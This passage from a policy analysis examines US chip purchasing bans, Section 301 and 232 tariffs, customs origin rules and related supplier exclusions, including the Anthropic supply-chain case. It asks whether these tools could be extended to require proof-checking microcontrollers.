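The number of companies that would find a listed chip is even more doubtful. The FAR Council assumes that 5 per cent of the prime contractors and subcontractors making inquiries would have something to disclose, but its figure of 2,295 companies is 5 per cent of the prime contractors alone. Five per cent of both groups would be 13,770 companies. If each had to replace one product at the assumed $50,000, replacement would cost $689 million in the first year, more than the entire published estimate for that year.

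Even five per cent may be too low. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, products with confirmed or probable chips from Chinese-owned contract manufacturers made up about two-thirds of sales. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey measured sales instead of counting companies and included manufacturers that Section 5949 does not name. Still, it would be surprising if only one federal contractor in twenty found any chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC.

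The FAR Council estimates that removing listed chips from a manufactured product costs $150,000 to $500,000, including redesign, prototypes and testing, which gives some idea of what a function requirement might cost. The estimate assumes that the replacement chip already exists. A pump maker that needed a proof-checking microcontroller would have similar expenses, but someone would first have to develop the chip and write a specification for the pump.

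### What industry objected to

Eighteen organisations and individuals responded to the advance notice in 2024. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2024) began its comments by supporting the goal of a stronger American chip industry. NDIA, which represents more than 1,700 defence companies, also responded. The FAR Council summarises the responses without naming who made each point. Some companies and associations warned against going beyond what Congress had required. Others pointed out that a listed chip can enter a product at almost any stage of manufacturing. Respondents also wanted lower compliance costs and protection for confidential business information, and some suggested that contracting officers should decide case by case when to apply the ban.

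The comments softened the ban somewhat. The 2024 notice proposed applying it to all solicitations and contracts, including those for commercial items, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Chips on the Table* (2024). The 2026 version exempts most commercial services and gives commercial suppliers with no alternative source an extra year. The FAR Council refused a complete exemption for commercial products, citing national security, and did not give contracting officers the discretion some respondents wanted.

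Despite these concessions, the Professional Services Council objected in comments on the proposed rule that it was still too broad in practice and would create new compliance burdens across a wide range of contracts (PSC 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026) advised companies to start mapping their supply chains before the rule takes effect.

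The industry's complaint about scope would apply more strongly to a proof-checking requirement. Under Section 5949, a company can finish its inquiry once it knows who designed, made and supplied its chips. Under a proof-checking requirement, it would also need technical evidence about each relevant chip, even when nobody questions the supplier's origin.

### The decision against a parts list

A company could answer many questions about its chips with a hardware bill of materials, which lists every component in a product and its maker. The FAR Council considered requiring contractors to submit these lists as evidence of compliance, but decided against it for now because of the likely cost and how much the electronics industry currently uses them. It argues that an inquiry and a certificate are enough because the consequences of breaking the rules will deter contractors.

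Deterrence works best on companies that know who made their chips. A pump maker that knowingly conceals an SMIC chip takes a risk, but the proposed rule protects one that honestly relies on a wrong certificate. A parts list would give officials something to check against other records. They might notice, for example, that a pump maker had certified a board containing a microcontroller model that its designer makes only in Shanghai.

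The FAR Council said that a future rule could require bills of materials if the industry adopts them more widely. Such a rule would also help enforce a requirement for proof-checking hardware. Exact part numbers would let an agency look up which microcontrollers had passed an approved test for proof-checking circuitry, instead of having to accept the seller's word. The list alone would not be enough, because a part number does not prove that a particular chip matches the design it identifies.

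The statute already provides for better records. It gave the Commerce Department until December 2024 to establish a "microelectronics traceability and diversification initiative" with other agencies and in consultation with industry. The initiative must develop a way to trace chips, and the intellectual property in them, from design to disposal across the federal purchasing system. It must also develop policies and plans to support a requirement to document the chips in government systems, including where they were designed and made, how many the government bought and the "technologies used".

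Officials could interpret "technologies used" to include security features as well as a chip's origin, in which case the records might show which chips contain a proof checker. The initiative must also produce a framework for assessing chips' security weaknesses, risk of tampering, and origin. The statute directs the Federal Acquisition Security Council to recommend any further regulations needed to reduce supply-chain risks, taking into account existing standards with different levels of security.

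The FAR Council's proposal does not implement these parts of the statute. It covers the prohibitions, waivers, effective date and contractors' duties, and leaves the traceability initiative to Commerce. Under the proposal, a pump maker could therefore complete the process without giving the government a list of the chips in its pump.

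## American tariffs on Chinese legacy chips

The purchasing ban will leave private companies free to use chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Tariffs affect private buyers too, by raising the price of chips imported from China. The United States put a 25 per cent duty on Chinese semiconductors in 2018, after a Section 301 investigation into China's practice of making foreign companies hand over technology. It doubled the duty to 50 per cent on January 1, 2025.

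Nine days before that increase, USTR (2024) announced a second investigation, into China's efforts to dominate the semiconductor industry. The Congressional Research Service says the investigation focused on legacy chips and their use in critical industries such as cars, medical devices and electric power. It also covered wafers of silicon carbide, a material that lets chips work at higher voltages. On December 23, 2025, exactly a year after opening the case, USTR ruled against China and created an additional tariff, set at 0 per cent until June 23, 2027. USTR must announce the new rate by May 24 of that year.

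The zero rate was a diplomatic compromise. TTNews' *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* reports that the investigation began under President Biden and ended during a tariff truce between President Trump and Xi Jinping. JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* argues that the unspecified rate gives Trump something to trade in later talks. USTR has committed to an increase but has set no minimum, so the notice allows anything from a token duty to a prohibitive one.

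### Why USTR acted

Section 301 lets USTR respond to a foreign practice that is unreasonable and burdens American commerce. USTR argues that the Chinese government controls its chip industry so tightly that companies have little freedom to ignore official plans. It says the government also helps them with state money, barriers to foreign competitors, forced technology transfer and labour practices that keep wages down. According to USTR, foreign companies can't match a state's resources, so they lose sales and invest less. Their customers then come to depend on Chinese suppliers, which lets Beijing pressure other countries.

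Most of the evidence in USTR's notice comes from Chinese planning documents. USTR counts more than 100 national and local plans for the chip industry over 25 years, with over 170 numerical targets. The last market-share targets China published were 56 per cent of international sales and 80 per cent of domestic sales. USTR cites China's export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony as evidence that China would exploit its position. Beijing applied those restrictions regardless of who wanted the minerals or why.

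Planners' targets may be quite different from what factories achieved, but market data gives USTR's argument some support. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates from the research firm IC Insights that China's share of the market for 28- to 65-nanometre chips rose from 18 per cent in 2020 to 31.5 per cent in 2023. World capacity for mature-node chips grew by 41.6 per cent over the same period, and more than half of the growth was in China. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from subsidies, but the Congressional Research Service also counts over $150 billion in announced state funding.

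USTR's complaints in its notice are about lost business and dependence on one country, not about how the chips behave. The FAR Council, by contrast, justifies the purchasing ban partly by the risk of a hidden back door. Adding a proof checker would do nothing to resolve the dispute behind the tariff, because a Chinese microcontroller with a flawless one would still come from a subsidised industry, and Beijing could still block its export.

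### What the customs codes record

The duty on a shipment depends on its value, its country of origin and its code in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, the official classification of imported goods. The new tariff applies to Chinese products under eighteen codes, which are in chapters 28, 38 and 85, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). A microcontroller belongs under 8542.31.00, "Electronic integrated circuits: processors and controllers".

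That code covers both the 40-nanometre chip in a water pump and the most advanced processor a Chinese factory can make. None of the eighteen codes distinguishes chips by process node, so an investigation focused on legacy chips has produced a tariff on chips of every generation. This may make little practical difference for now, since China is much stronger in older chips than in new ones. But as China catches up, the tariff will apply to its newer chips without any change in the rules.

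The codes don't record safety features either. A controller that accepts any command has the same code as one that requires a proof. The government could create a separate code for chips with proof-checking circuitry, but the importer would need evidence that a shipment qualified for it, and a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at the package.

### Which step makes a chip Chinese

A chip can pass through several countries on its way to a customer. American customs officials treat it as coming from the country where it underwent a "substantial transformation", a process that gives a product a new name, character or use. For chips, that process is now the fabrication of circuits on the wafer.

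U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of micro controller integrated circuits* (2025) applies this test to a chip much like the one in the pump. Nuvoton planned to import a microcontroller that runs the power converter on the back of a solar panel. The blank wafer could come from Japan, the United States, Taiwan or elsewhere. A factory in Singapore formed the circuits, and another in Japan tested them. Workers in China cut up the wafer, wired the chips and sealed them in plastic. A company in South Korea loaded the firmware, the permanent software that tells the chip what to do. Customs officials ruled that the chip came from Singapore because its electrical design and function were complete when it left the factory there.

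That ruling was about the country-of-origin label. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of integrated circuits* (2025) uses the same test for Section 301 duties. It finds that South Korea is the country of origin of an LED backlight controller that Magnachip fabricates there and packages in China. TariffLens' *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* cites the test for Section 301 duties on processors that combine several pieces of silicon in one package.

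An earlier customs ruling, TariffLens' *19 U.S.C. 1304; semiconductor devices; 19 CFR 134.46;may mislead or deceive*, instead treats assembly and sealing as the substantial transformation, relying on a 1980 decision. By that test, Magnachip's controller would have been Chinese, and a chip that SMIC fabricated in Shanghai and sent to Malaysia for packaging would have been Malaysian. The recent rulings imply that the SMIC chip is Chinese and owes the tariff.

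Under the current test, fabrication determines a chip's origin, and a proof-checking circuit in the silicon is made during that step. A checker in firmware is added later. The Nuvoton ruling implies that loading it would not change the origin, so a chip fabricated in Shanghai would still count as Chinese if a company installed the checker in Seoul.

Customs officials considered in some detail what the Nuvoton chip does, but only to decide which factory had given the chip its function. They relied on the importer's written description. The ruling holds only if that description is accurate, and officials may check it later. Similarly, under the purchasing ban, a seller can usually rely on its supplier's certificate.

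### More duties on Chinese goods

The chip tariff comes from one of several Section 301 cases that affect Chinese products. Since July 24, 2026, most goods from China have also carried a 12.5 per cent duty because, according to USTR, China doesn't effectively ban imports made with forced labour. Thompson Coburn's *Trade Alerts, Imports* (2026) explains that importers pay this duty on top of earlier Section 301 duties, but not on top of duties under Section 232, the national security law. A long list of products is exempt.

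On November 25, USTR (2026) announced it had found that fourteen economies, including China, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan, have more manufacturing capacity than the market can support. It proposed new tariffs on all of them. Almazora (2026) describes the plan as part of an effort to rebuild a tariff programme that federal courts had cut down twice in 2026. The announcement came a week after a summit between Trump and Xi (The Star, 2026). It also followed midterm elections in which, according to Brown (2026), Democrats did well because of worries about the cost of living.

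Most Chinese goods would face a rate of up to 20 per cent. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that a second group would face up to 10 per cent and a third would be exempt. The 20 per cent includes the forced labour duty, so the increase for the main group would be at most 7.5 percentage points. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, similarly said that the plan would add only "a few percentage points", according to Inquisitr's *Trump administration proposes 20% duty on most Chinese imports* (2026). The duties from 2018 would still apply on top. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) puts the combined rate above 40 per cent for some products, and chips already face 50 per cent from the 2018 case alone.

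The proposal is open for written comments until January 5, 2027, and hearings start on January 25. Almazora mentions that the tariffs could start in January, which would leave USTR only a few days after the hearings begin. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the tariffs would make excess capacity harder to solve. The tariffs depend on a product's origin, with a different rate for each economy. Unless USTR exempts it, the microcontroller from Dresden could face up to 15 per cent as a European product, with or without a proof checker.

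### The same microcontroller in a thermostat

Take a microcontroller that costs one dollar and comes from a factory in Shanghai. An American thermostat maker imports it as a loose part. The ordinary duty on integrated circuits is zero, so the cost comes from the Section 301 cases:

| Section 301 case | Rate in December 2026 | Duty on a $1 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | 50 per cent | 50 cents |
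| Chip industry | 0 per cent until June 23, 2027 | Nothing yet |
| Forced labour | 12.5 per cent, unless the chip is exempt | Up to 12.5 cents |
| Excess capacity | Proposed; up to 20 per cent, including the forced labour duty | Up to 7.5 cents more |

The importer therefore owes between 50 and 62.5 cents, and could owe 70 cents under the November proposal. If USTR set the new chip rate at 25 per cent in June, the maximum would reach 95 cents.

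The chip tariff covers eighteen product codes, and thermostats aren't among them. If a Chinese company puts a microcontroller from Shanghai into a thermostat and ships it to the United States, customs officials classify the import as a thermostat. The importer pays any duties on Chinese thermostats but owes nothing under the chip tariff, even if the chip rate rises to 100 per cent. If the company moves assembly to Mexico and the work there counts as a substantial transformation, customs no longer treats the thermostat as a Chinese product, even though the microcontroller still comes from Shanghai.

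The purchasing ban would stop a federal agency from buying either thermostat if SMIC had made the microcontroller. But neither the ban nor the chip tariff would affect a homeowner who buys the imported one.

This gap is surprising because USTR opened its investigation partly to examine Chinese chips inside finished products. The tariff it chose mainly affects companies that import chips to build products in the United States. A foreign manufacturer can avoid it by assembling the product before exporting it to the United States.

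### Proposals to tax chips inside products

Congress could close the gap by putting tariffs on imports that contain Chinese chips. The Congressional Research Service lists this option, but notes that other American tariffs have exempted electronics. JD Supra suggests charging duty only on the value of the chips in a finished product, based on the existing duties on products that contain steel and aluminium. At 50 per cent, the thermostat's microcontroller would again cost an extra 50 cents, wherever the thermostat was assembled.

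Finding out what to tax would be difficult because the importer would need to know where each chip was fabricated and what it was worth. Contractors don't need to know prices under Section 5949. Importers might manage this for a thermostat, but an average car has over 1,700 chips, many of them worth a few cents and inside parts from other suppliers. Officials would either need a hardware bill of materials with prices or have to accept estimates.

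Such lists would also help enforce a safety requirement, but ordinary importers as well as federal contractors would then bear the cost that deterred the FAR Council from requiring the lists.

The Trump administration has considered something similar under Section 232. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* covers an August 2026 report on the idea. Laptops and servers contain expensive chips, so they are an obvious first target for tariffs meant to attract investment in chip factories. A safety agency would probably care more about pumps, vehicles and laboratory equipment.

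### The Section 232 tariff and its exemptions

Section 232 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and a tariff under it can apply to every country. Trump used it for semiconductors on January 14, 2026. The plan had two phases, according to a South Korean news article, *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비* (황, 2026). The first put a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced computing chips, but exempted those for American data centres, research and development, start-ups and the public sector. A thermostat's microcontroller isn't an advanced computing chip, so this tariff didn't apply to it.

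The second phase would be a broader chip tariff, with an offset programme that gives better terms to companies investing in American chip production. A review that could have removed the data-centre exemption was due on July 1. It had still not appeared in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the clearest description so far of the broader tariff that might follow. In The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), he says that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty, while those that don't build there should expect tariffs. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* says the exemption is for companies that commit to American manufacturing. The difference matters because a company can commit years before its factory produces anything.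 Lutnick did not give a rate, a starting date or a list of products, and the administration had not issued the broader tariff by early December.

Chinese analysts criticised the idea in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article for the state-run Global Times. One of them, Xiang Ligang, described it as an attempt to use access to the American market to influence where companies build. That is a fair description of Lutnick's plan, and it makes the plan relevant to proof-checking hardware, because a government that can offer companies lower duties for building factories might also offer them for adding proof-checking circuits to chips.

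The United States already has a tariff that works this way on polysilicon, the refined silicon used in solar panels and chips. Section 232 duties on polysilicon and products made from it took effect on December 4, 2026. The duty on polysilicon ingots, for example, is $100 per kilogram plus, for most countries, 15 per cent of their value. The ingots fall under code 2804.61.00, which is also one of the eighteen codes in the Section 301 chip tariff.

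Newsroom America describes two forms of tariff relief. If the Commerce Department has accepted a company's plan to move production to the United States, the company can import under a special code, but only the products and quantities in the plan. Other special codes cover goods that fall into the taxed categories but contain no polysilicon.

### How relief could favour certified chips

A tariff with conditional relief is the closest existing tariff model for promoting proof-checking hardware. An ordinary origin-based tariff gives a chipmaker a reason to move its factory but not to change its design. With conditional relief, the government can make the lower rate depend on the design. For example, it could impose a 25 per cent tariff on microcontrollers from every country and waive it for models with approved proof-checking circuitry. Commerce would publish a list of approved models, and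 an importer would claim a special code by giving the part number and certificate. Whether Section 232 would allow such a condition is a separate question.

A tariff waiver for certified chips would work well only if the tariff applied to every country. The Section 301 chip duty applies only to Chinese chips, so a waiver would be worthless to a company making microcontrollers in Dresden. Certification would exempt a chip from Shanghai from a 50% duty, which is a strong incentive, but the US Trade Representative would be giving up its duty on the industry it accuses of unfair competition.

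Waiving the 25 per cent tariff would save buyers 25 cents on a one-dollar chip. They would have a good reason to choose a chip with the proof-checking circuit if it added ten cents to the price, but would do better to pay the tariff if it added forty. On a 20-cent microcontroller, the waiver would save only five cents, and the circuit might take up a larger share of the chip. The incentive would be weakest for the cheapest controllers, which also have the least room for the circuit.

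Buyers would also have to pay to redesign their products. If that cost $150,000 to $500,000 per product, as the FAR Council estimates for the purchasing ban, a company saving 25 cents a chip would need to import between 600,000 and two million chips to recover the cost, even if the certified version were no more expensive than the old one. A thermostat maker might import that many, but a company that sells a few thousand laboratory machines a year would probably pay the tariff and keep its existing design.

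No commercial microcontroller has proof-checking circuitry yet, so if Commerce waived duties only for chips that already have it, nobody could claim the waiver at first. The polysilicon case offers a partial solution. Commerce could accept a company's plan to add the circuit by a certain date and, until then, waive the duty on a fixed quantity of its existing chips. That would help pay for development, but uncertified chips would enter duty-free until the deadline, and the government would need a way to recover the waived duties if the company didn't add the circuit in time.

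Lutnick's exemption for American manufacturing would weaken the incentive, because a company that could reach a zero rate by building an American factory would have no tariff reason to certify its chips unless the government required both. Import duties also don't apply to chips made and sold in the United States, so no tariff would make a company that produces microcontrollers in Texas for American pumps add proof checkers.

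## Similar bans on other equipment and suppliers

A company can pay a tariff and keep importing, and Section 5949 limits only what the government buys. Some other American measures restrict private business more, and a few are based partly on what a product can do. For government computers, China lists approved processors rather than banned ones.

| Measure | Target | Test | Who shows compliance | Consequence |
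|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Telecoms and camera equipment from five Chinese companies and any that officials add | Maker's name | Federal contractors | Report within one business day; possible fraud case |
| Connected-vehicle rule | Chinese and Russian software and radio hardware in cars | Ownership, control or jurisdiction | Importers and carmakers | Fines; up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
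| Draft circuit board rule | Boards from four countries in sensitive military systems | Maker's location or control | Contractors and all their suppliers | No sale without a waiver |
| Supply chain act of 2018 | Any supplier that an agency finds risky | Case-by-case finding | Contractors | Removal from agency systems |
| China's processor list | Processors not on the list | Published list of models | Chipmakers | No sale to most government offices |

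### What contractors use themselves

Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 has two parts. The first, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying certain Chinese telecommunications or video equipment, as well as systems and services that use it as an essential component (Federal Register 2020). The ban covers all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua used for purposes such as public safety and guarding critical infrastructure.

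The second part took effect a year later and bars agencies from contracting with any company that uses the equipment, even for work unrelated to the government. A pump maker that uses Huawei routers in its head office could therefore lose an Army contract, even though its pumps contain no Huawei parts. Congress left this kind of ban out of Section 5949.

Under a similar rule for proof-checking hardware, companies that wanted federal work would need certified controllers in their own factories, including on production lines that serve only private customers. That would greatly extend the government's influence, but companies would find it hard to comply because microcontrollers are hidden inside machines that other companies built, whereas a router usually has its maker's name on the case.

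The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), limits a reasonable inquiry to information the company already has. A manufacturer that never knew which chips control its presses could honestly report that it had found nothing.

The clause does not require contractors to pass the own-use ban down to subcontractors. But according to Feldesman's *Section 889, The “Huawei Ban” in Federal Contracts*, a contractor can still break the rule if it effectively uses banned equipment in a supplier's system. A contractor that discovers banned equipment while working on a contract must report it within one business day and, within ten more business days, explain how it tried to prevent the problem. The clause sets no fine, but a company that lies to win a contract risks a fraud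 case under the False Claims Act.

Section 889 also contains a limited test based on what equipment can do. Contractors may supply Huawei equipment that cannot redirect users' data traffic or let anyone see the data. A ban on Chinese microcontrollers could have a similar exemption for chips that block unproved commands. But this would only relax a rule about origin, just as Section 889 exempts some Huawei equipment without setting security requirements for American companies' routers.

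Congress chose a narrower own-use ban for biotechnology in the BIOSECURE Act of December 2025. Duffy, Ostrau and colleagues report in *NDAA Expands US Trade, Technology, and Security Regulations in 2026* that the act bars agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment from listed biotechnology firms to perform the contract. Existing dealings with those firms can be wound down over five years once the purchasing rules are in place. The act could well cover DNA synthesisers, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to control, but it would bar them based on who made them, regardless of what they can synthesise.

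### Declarations for connected cars

The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule applies to private sales. It bans Chinese and Russian software for connectivity or automated driving starting with model year 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year.

The rule combines a function test with an origin test. It covers only hardware that is programmable and directly enables radio communication above 450 megahertz. The definition in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) names microcontrollers but leaves out diodes and common types of transistor. A safety requirement could use similar wording to cover programmable parts that directly control braking or steering, without covering all 1,700 chips in a car. The present rule doesn't cover most of these braking and steering parts because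 they don't handle radio signals.

The origin test is much wider than the one in Section 5949. It covers hardware designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by any company under Chinese ownership, control or jurisdiction. An American chipmaker's subsidiary counts if it is incorporated in China. If the European designer from the earlier example designed a microcontroller for car modems, the version made at SMIC's factory in Shanghai would be covered, while the version made in Dresden might not be.

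Importers must file a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before each model year's first import. In it, they certify that the hardware passes the origin test and that they have investigated their supply chain. They must also say who holds the evidence, which can be a hardware bill of materials, and keep their records for ten years. Commerce can check a declaration but doesn't have to.

Suppliers are often reluctant to show customers their trade secrets, so the rule lets them send confidential documents straight to Commerce. This would also help with proof-checking hardware, since a chipmaker might refuse to show its circuit design to every carmaker. Commerce could also require the importer to certify in the declaration that each controller has an approved proof checker.

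The rule also treats an importer as acting "knowingly" if it deliberately avoids learning where its parts come from or disregards a high probability that they are Chinese.

A company can apply for permission to import a banned part. It must describe what the part does, which security standards it follows and any technical controls that would reduce the risk. Commerce considers whether someone could use the part to steal data or operate the car remotely, and it can require an outside assessment. A Chinese supplier's customer could argue that a proof checker makes a controller safe enough to import, but the importer of a German controller would not have to make that argument.

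The software ban leaves out firmware, the code that directly controls a piece of hardware. Much of the code that a proof checker in a microcontroller would have to examine is firmware, so Commerce would need to change the definition as well as add a requirement.

There is little public evidence of how well the rule works. The hardware ban hasn't started, and Commerce does not publish its decisions on individual applications.

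### Technical evidence for circuit boards

On January 1, 2027, the Defense Department must stop buying certain printed circuit boards from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The U.S. Code's *Additional requirements pertaining to printed circuit boards* sets this date, exempts very small purchases and allows waivers. The department published an advance notice on July 2, 2026. An advance notice comes before a proposed rule and a final rule, so the ban will probably begin before the detailed rules are ready.

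Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026) explains that the ban would cover boards in products made specially for the department. For commercial products, it would apply only to boards in weapons, military command systems and other systems the department considers sensitive. An ordinary water pump on an Army base would probably be exempt.

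The department proposes to judge waiver requests partly by technical standards covering supply chain integrity, manufacturing traceability, checks on trusted facilities, and the protection of sensitive government information (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Seeks Input on DFARS Rule for Printed Circuit Boards*). A contractor would need outside certificates and detailed production records. It would also have to explain why no other board was available and how it planned to switch to an American or allied supplier.

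Contractors would have to pass these duties to suppliers at every level and could not withhold production data from the government as a trade secret. They would keep images from the verification process for ten years after the last delivery or for as long as the military system remained in use, whichever was longer.

The circuit board rule requires far more evidence from sellers than Section 5949, for which the FAR Council rejected even a compulsory parts list. The Defense Department can justify the expense of collecting that evidence more easily for a missile than the Council could for a printer. A proof-checking requirement would probably need similar evidence, so the circuit board rule could give suppliers practice in collecting it.

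The proposed standards deal with how and where a company makes a board, so a board could meet all of them and still let a motor run at any speed. But the department could later add a standard for proof-checking circuits, if an engineering body had written one. That would be a smaller change than replacing a list of countries with a functional test. *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026) notes that the same rulemaking would carry out a section of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020 that requires the department to set standards for trusted supply chains and operational security.

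### Excluding a company for how its product behaves

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency exclude a supplier after finding that it poses a supply-chain risk. In March 2026, the Defense Department used the act against Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that his department then ordered officials to remove Anthropic products within 180 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors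 from using the company as a subcontractor.

Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the exclusion, but on September 25 the court ruled two to one for the department. The case depended largely on the act's definition of supply-chain risk, which lists sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, and then adds "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the definition was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read "manipulate" as controlling something skilfully, so the definition depended on the company's actions and its motives were irrelevant.

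Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" describe deliberate, deceptive acts and that Congress did not intend to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling could let the government use the act to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

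The majority also accepted a complete exclusion instead of a more limited measure. It said that examining every use of Claude by every major contractor would have been slow, expensive and uncertain, and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break". Similar practical reasoning favours origin rules over function requirements for chips, because excluding a supplier is easier than investigating each product.

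A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the act (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, based on three earlier cases in which it reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

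In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower procurement law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim", and CCIA reports that the judge found unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals court said it did not disagree with that decision because the two laws define supply-chain risk differently.

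The government also changed its account of the California designation. Officials first announced that defence contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The later version is much narrower than Section 889, under which a contractor can lose federal work over equipment in an unrelated part of its business.

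The Anthropic case is a precedent for excluding a product because of what its supplier can make it do, even if the supplier is American. But the act would be a slow way for a safety agency to set a design standard, because officials have to make a finding about each supplier.

The ruling could even discourage proof-checking hardware, because these chips are supposed to refuse some commands. If the manufacturer kept the keys that control a chip's specification, the Defense Department could argue that the company was able to deny the military a function it needed. Under the majority's reading, good intentions would not protect the manufacturer. Military buyers would probably insist on holding the keys themselves.

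### China's approved processors

In December 2023, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing agency, published its first list of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that all 18 processors came from Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium, and none from Intel or AMD. Under new purchasing guidelines, government offices above the township level were to require listed products when buying desktop computers, laptops and servers.

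Companies must submit a processor's development documents and code to the agency to get it approved. According to the Financial Times, the main criterion is how much of the design, development and production takes place in China. The list therefore works largely as an origin rule, even though officials evaluate individual products. The agency publishes the results but not the detailed evidence behind them.

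A list of approved products could also enforce a function requirement. The chipmaker would supply the technical evidence once for all its customers, and a pump maker would only have to check that its controller is on the list.

An approved list also excludes every new chip until someone has tested it. Because no proof-checking microcontrollers are on sale, an American list would start out empty, and agencies could follow it only by giving up most electronic equipment. Congress faced a milder version of this problem with its December 2025 ban on computers and printers from certain Chinese companies. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on Procurement from Certain Foreign Sources* lets the Defense Department phase in the ban, with at least 10 per cent of the computers it acquires complying in fiscal year 2026 and 25 per cent in 2027. A proof-checking requirement could use rising shares in the same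 way, starting once the first approved chips were available.

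## The main views on turning these tools into a hardware requirement

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed extending Section 5949 or the Section 301 chip tariff to require proof-checking hardware. The companies and officials who argue about these two measures don't mention proof checking. Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to mandate hardware that won't run unproved code, but they don't mention purchasing rules or tariffs.

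People have taken positions on related questions, though, such as whether governments should require memory-safe processors or location checks in AI chips. Those positions suggest four views on extending the bans and tariffs. Applying them to proof-checking microcontrollers is an inference, and some of the people who hold them might object to it.

### A bill that would require a function

The closest current proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad, so that someone could verify whether a chip had been diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware,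 hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count. The toughest option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), is a chip that signals its location.

Congress may add this bill and two other chip measures to the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Section 5949 was part of the same annual law four years earlier. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three bills. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee has since backed a set of chip measures for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

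So Congress is at least willing to consider a trade rule that depends on what a chip can do. But the bill covers exports of advanced chips, and a chip that reports its location may still carry out a dangerous command. Proposals for chips that enforce rules themselves also tend to cover only AI hardware. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), for example, proposes adding its guarantees to the accelerators that run AI models.

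### Extending the tools

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their mandate with drug regulation. A company must show the US Food and Drug Administration that a drug meets safety standards before selling it, which gives the industry a reason to spend heavily on clinical trials. They expect a hardware mandate to draw similar investment into AI safety. By this reasoning, the fact that proof-checking microcontrollers don't exist is a reason to adopt the mandate, because chipmakers won't develop them until somebody has to buy them.

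In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro explains why regulating data centres isn't enough. People can run and modify small open models on ordinary computers, and a court can't hold anyone liable for a harmful model if nobody can trace it. But the harm generally comes from what a model does in the physical and social world. Omohundro suggests that drone and robot companies could stop any AI system from controlling their machines unless it has a reliable record of its origin. In many such machines, a microcontroller is the last component that could block a command.

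The closest case for putting a safety feature into purchasing rules concerns memory safety, which stops a program from reading or overwriting memory it shouldn't touch. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) write in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that memory errors have caused about two-thirds of critical security flaws for over twenty years, even though good protections now exist. They suspect a market failure, because a manufacturer pays for the protection immediately, while the cost of an attack comes later and falls mostly on other people.

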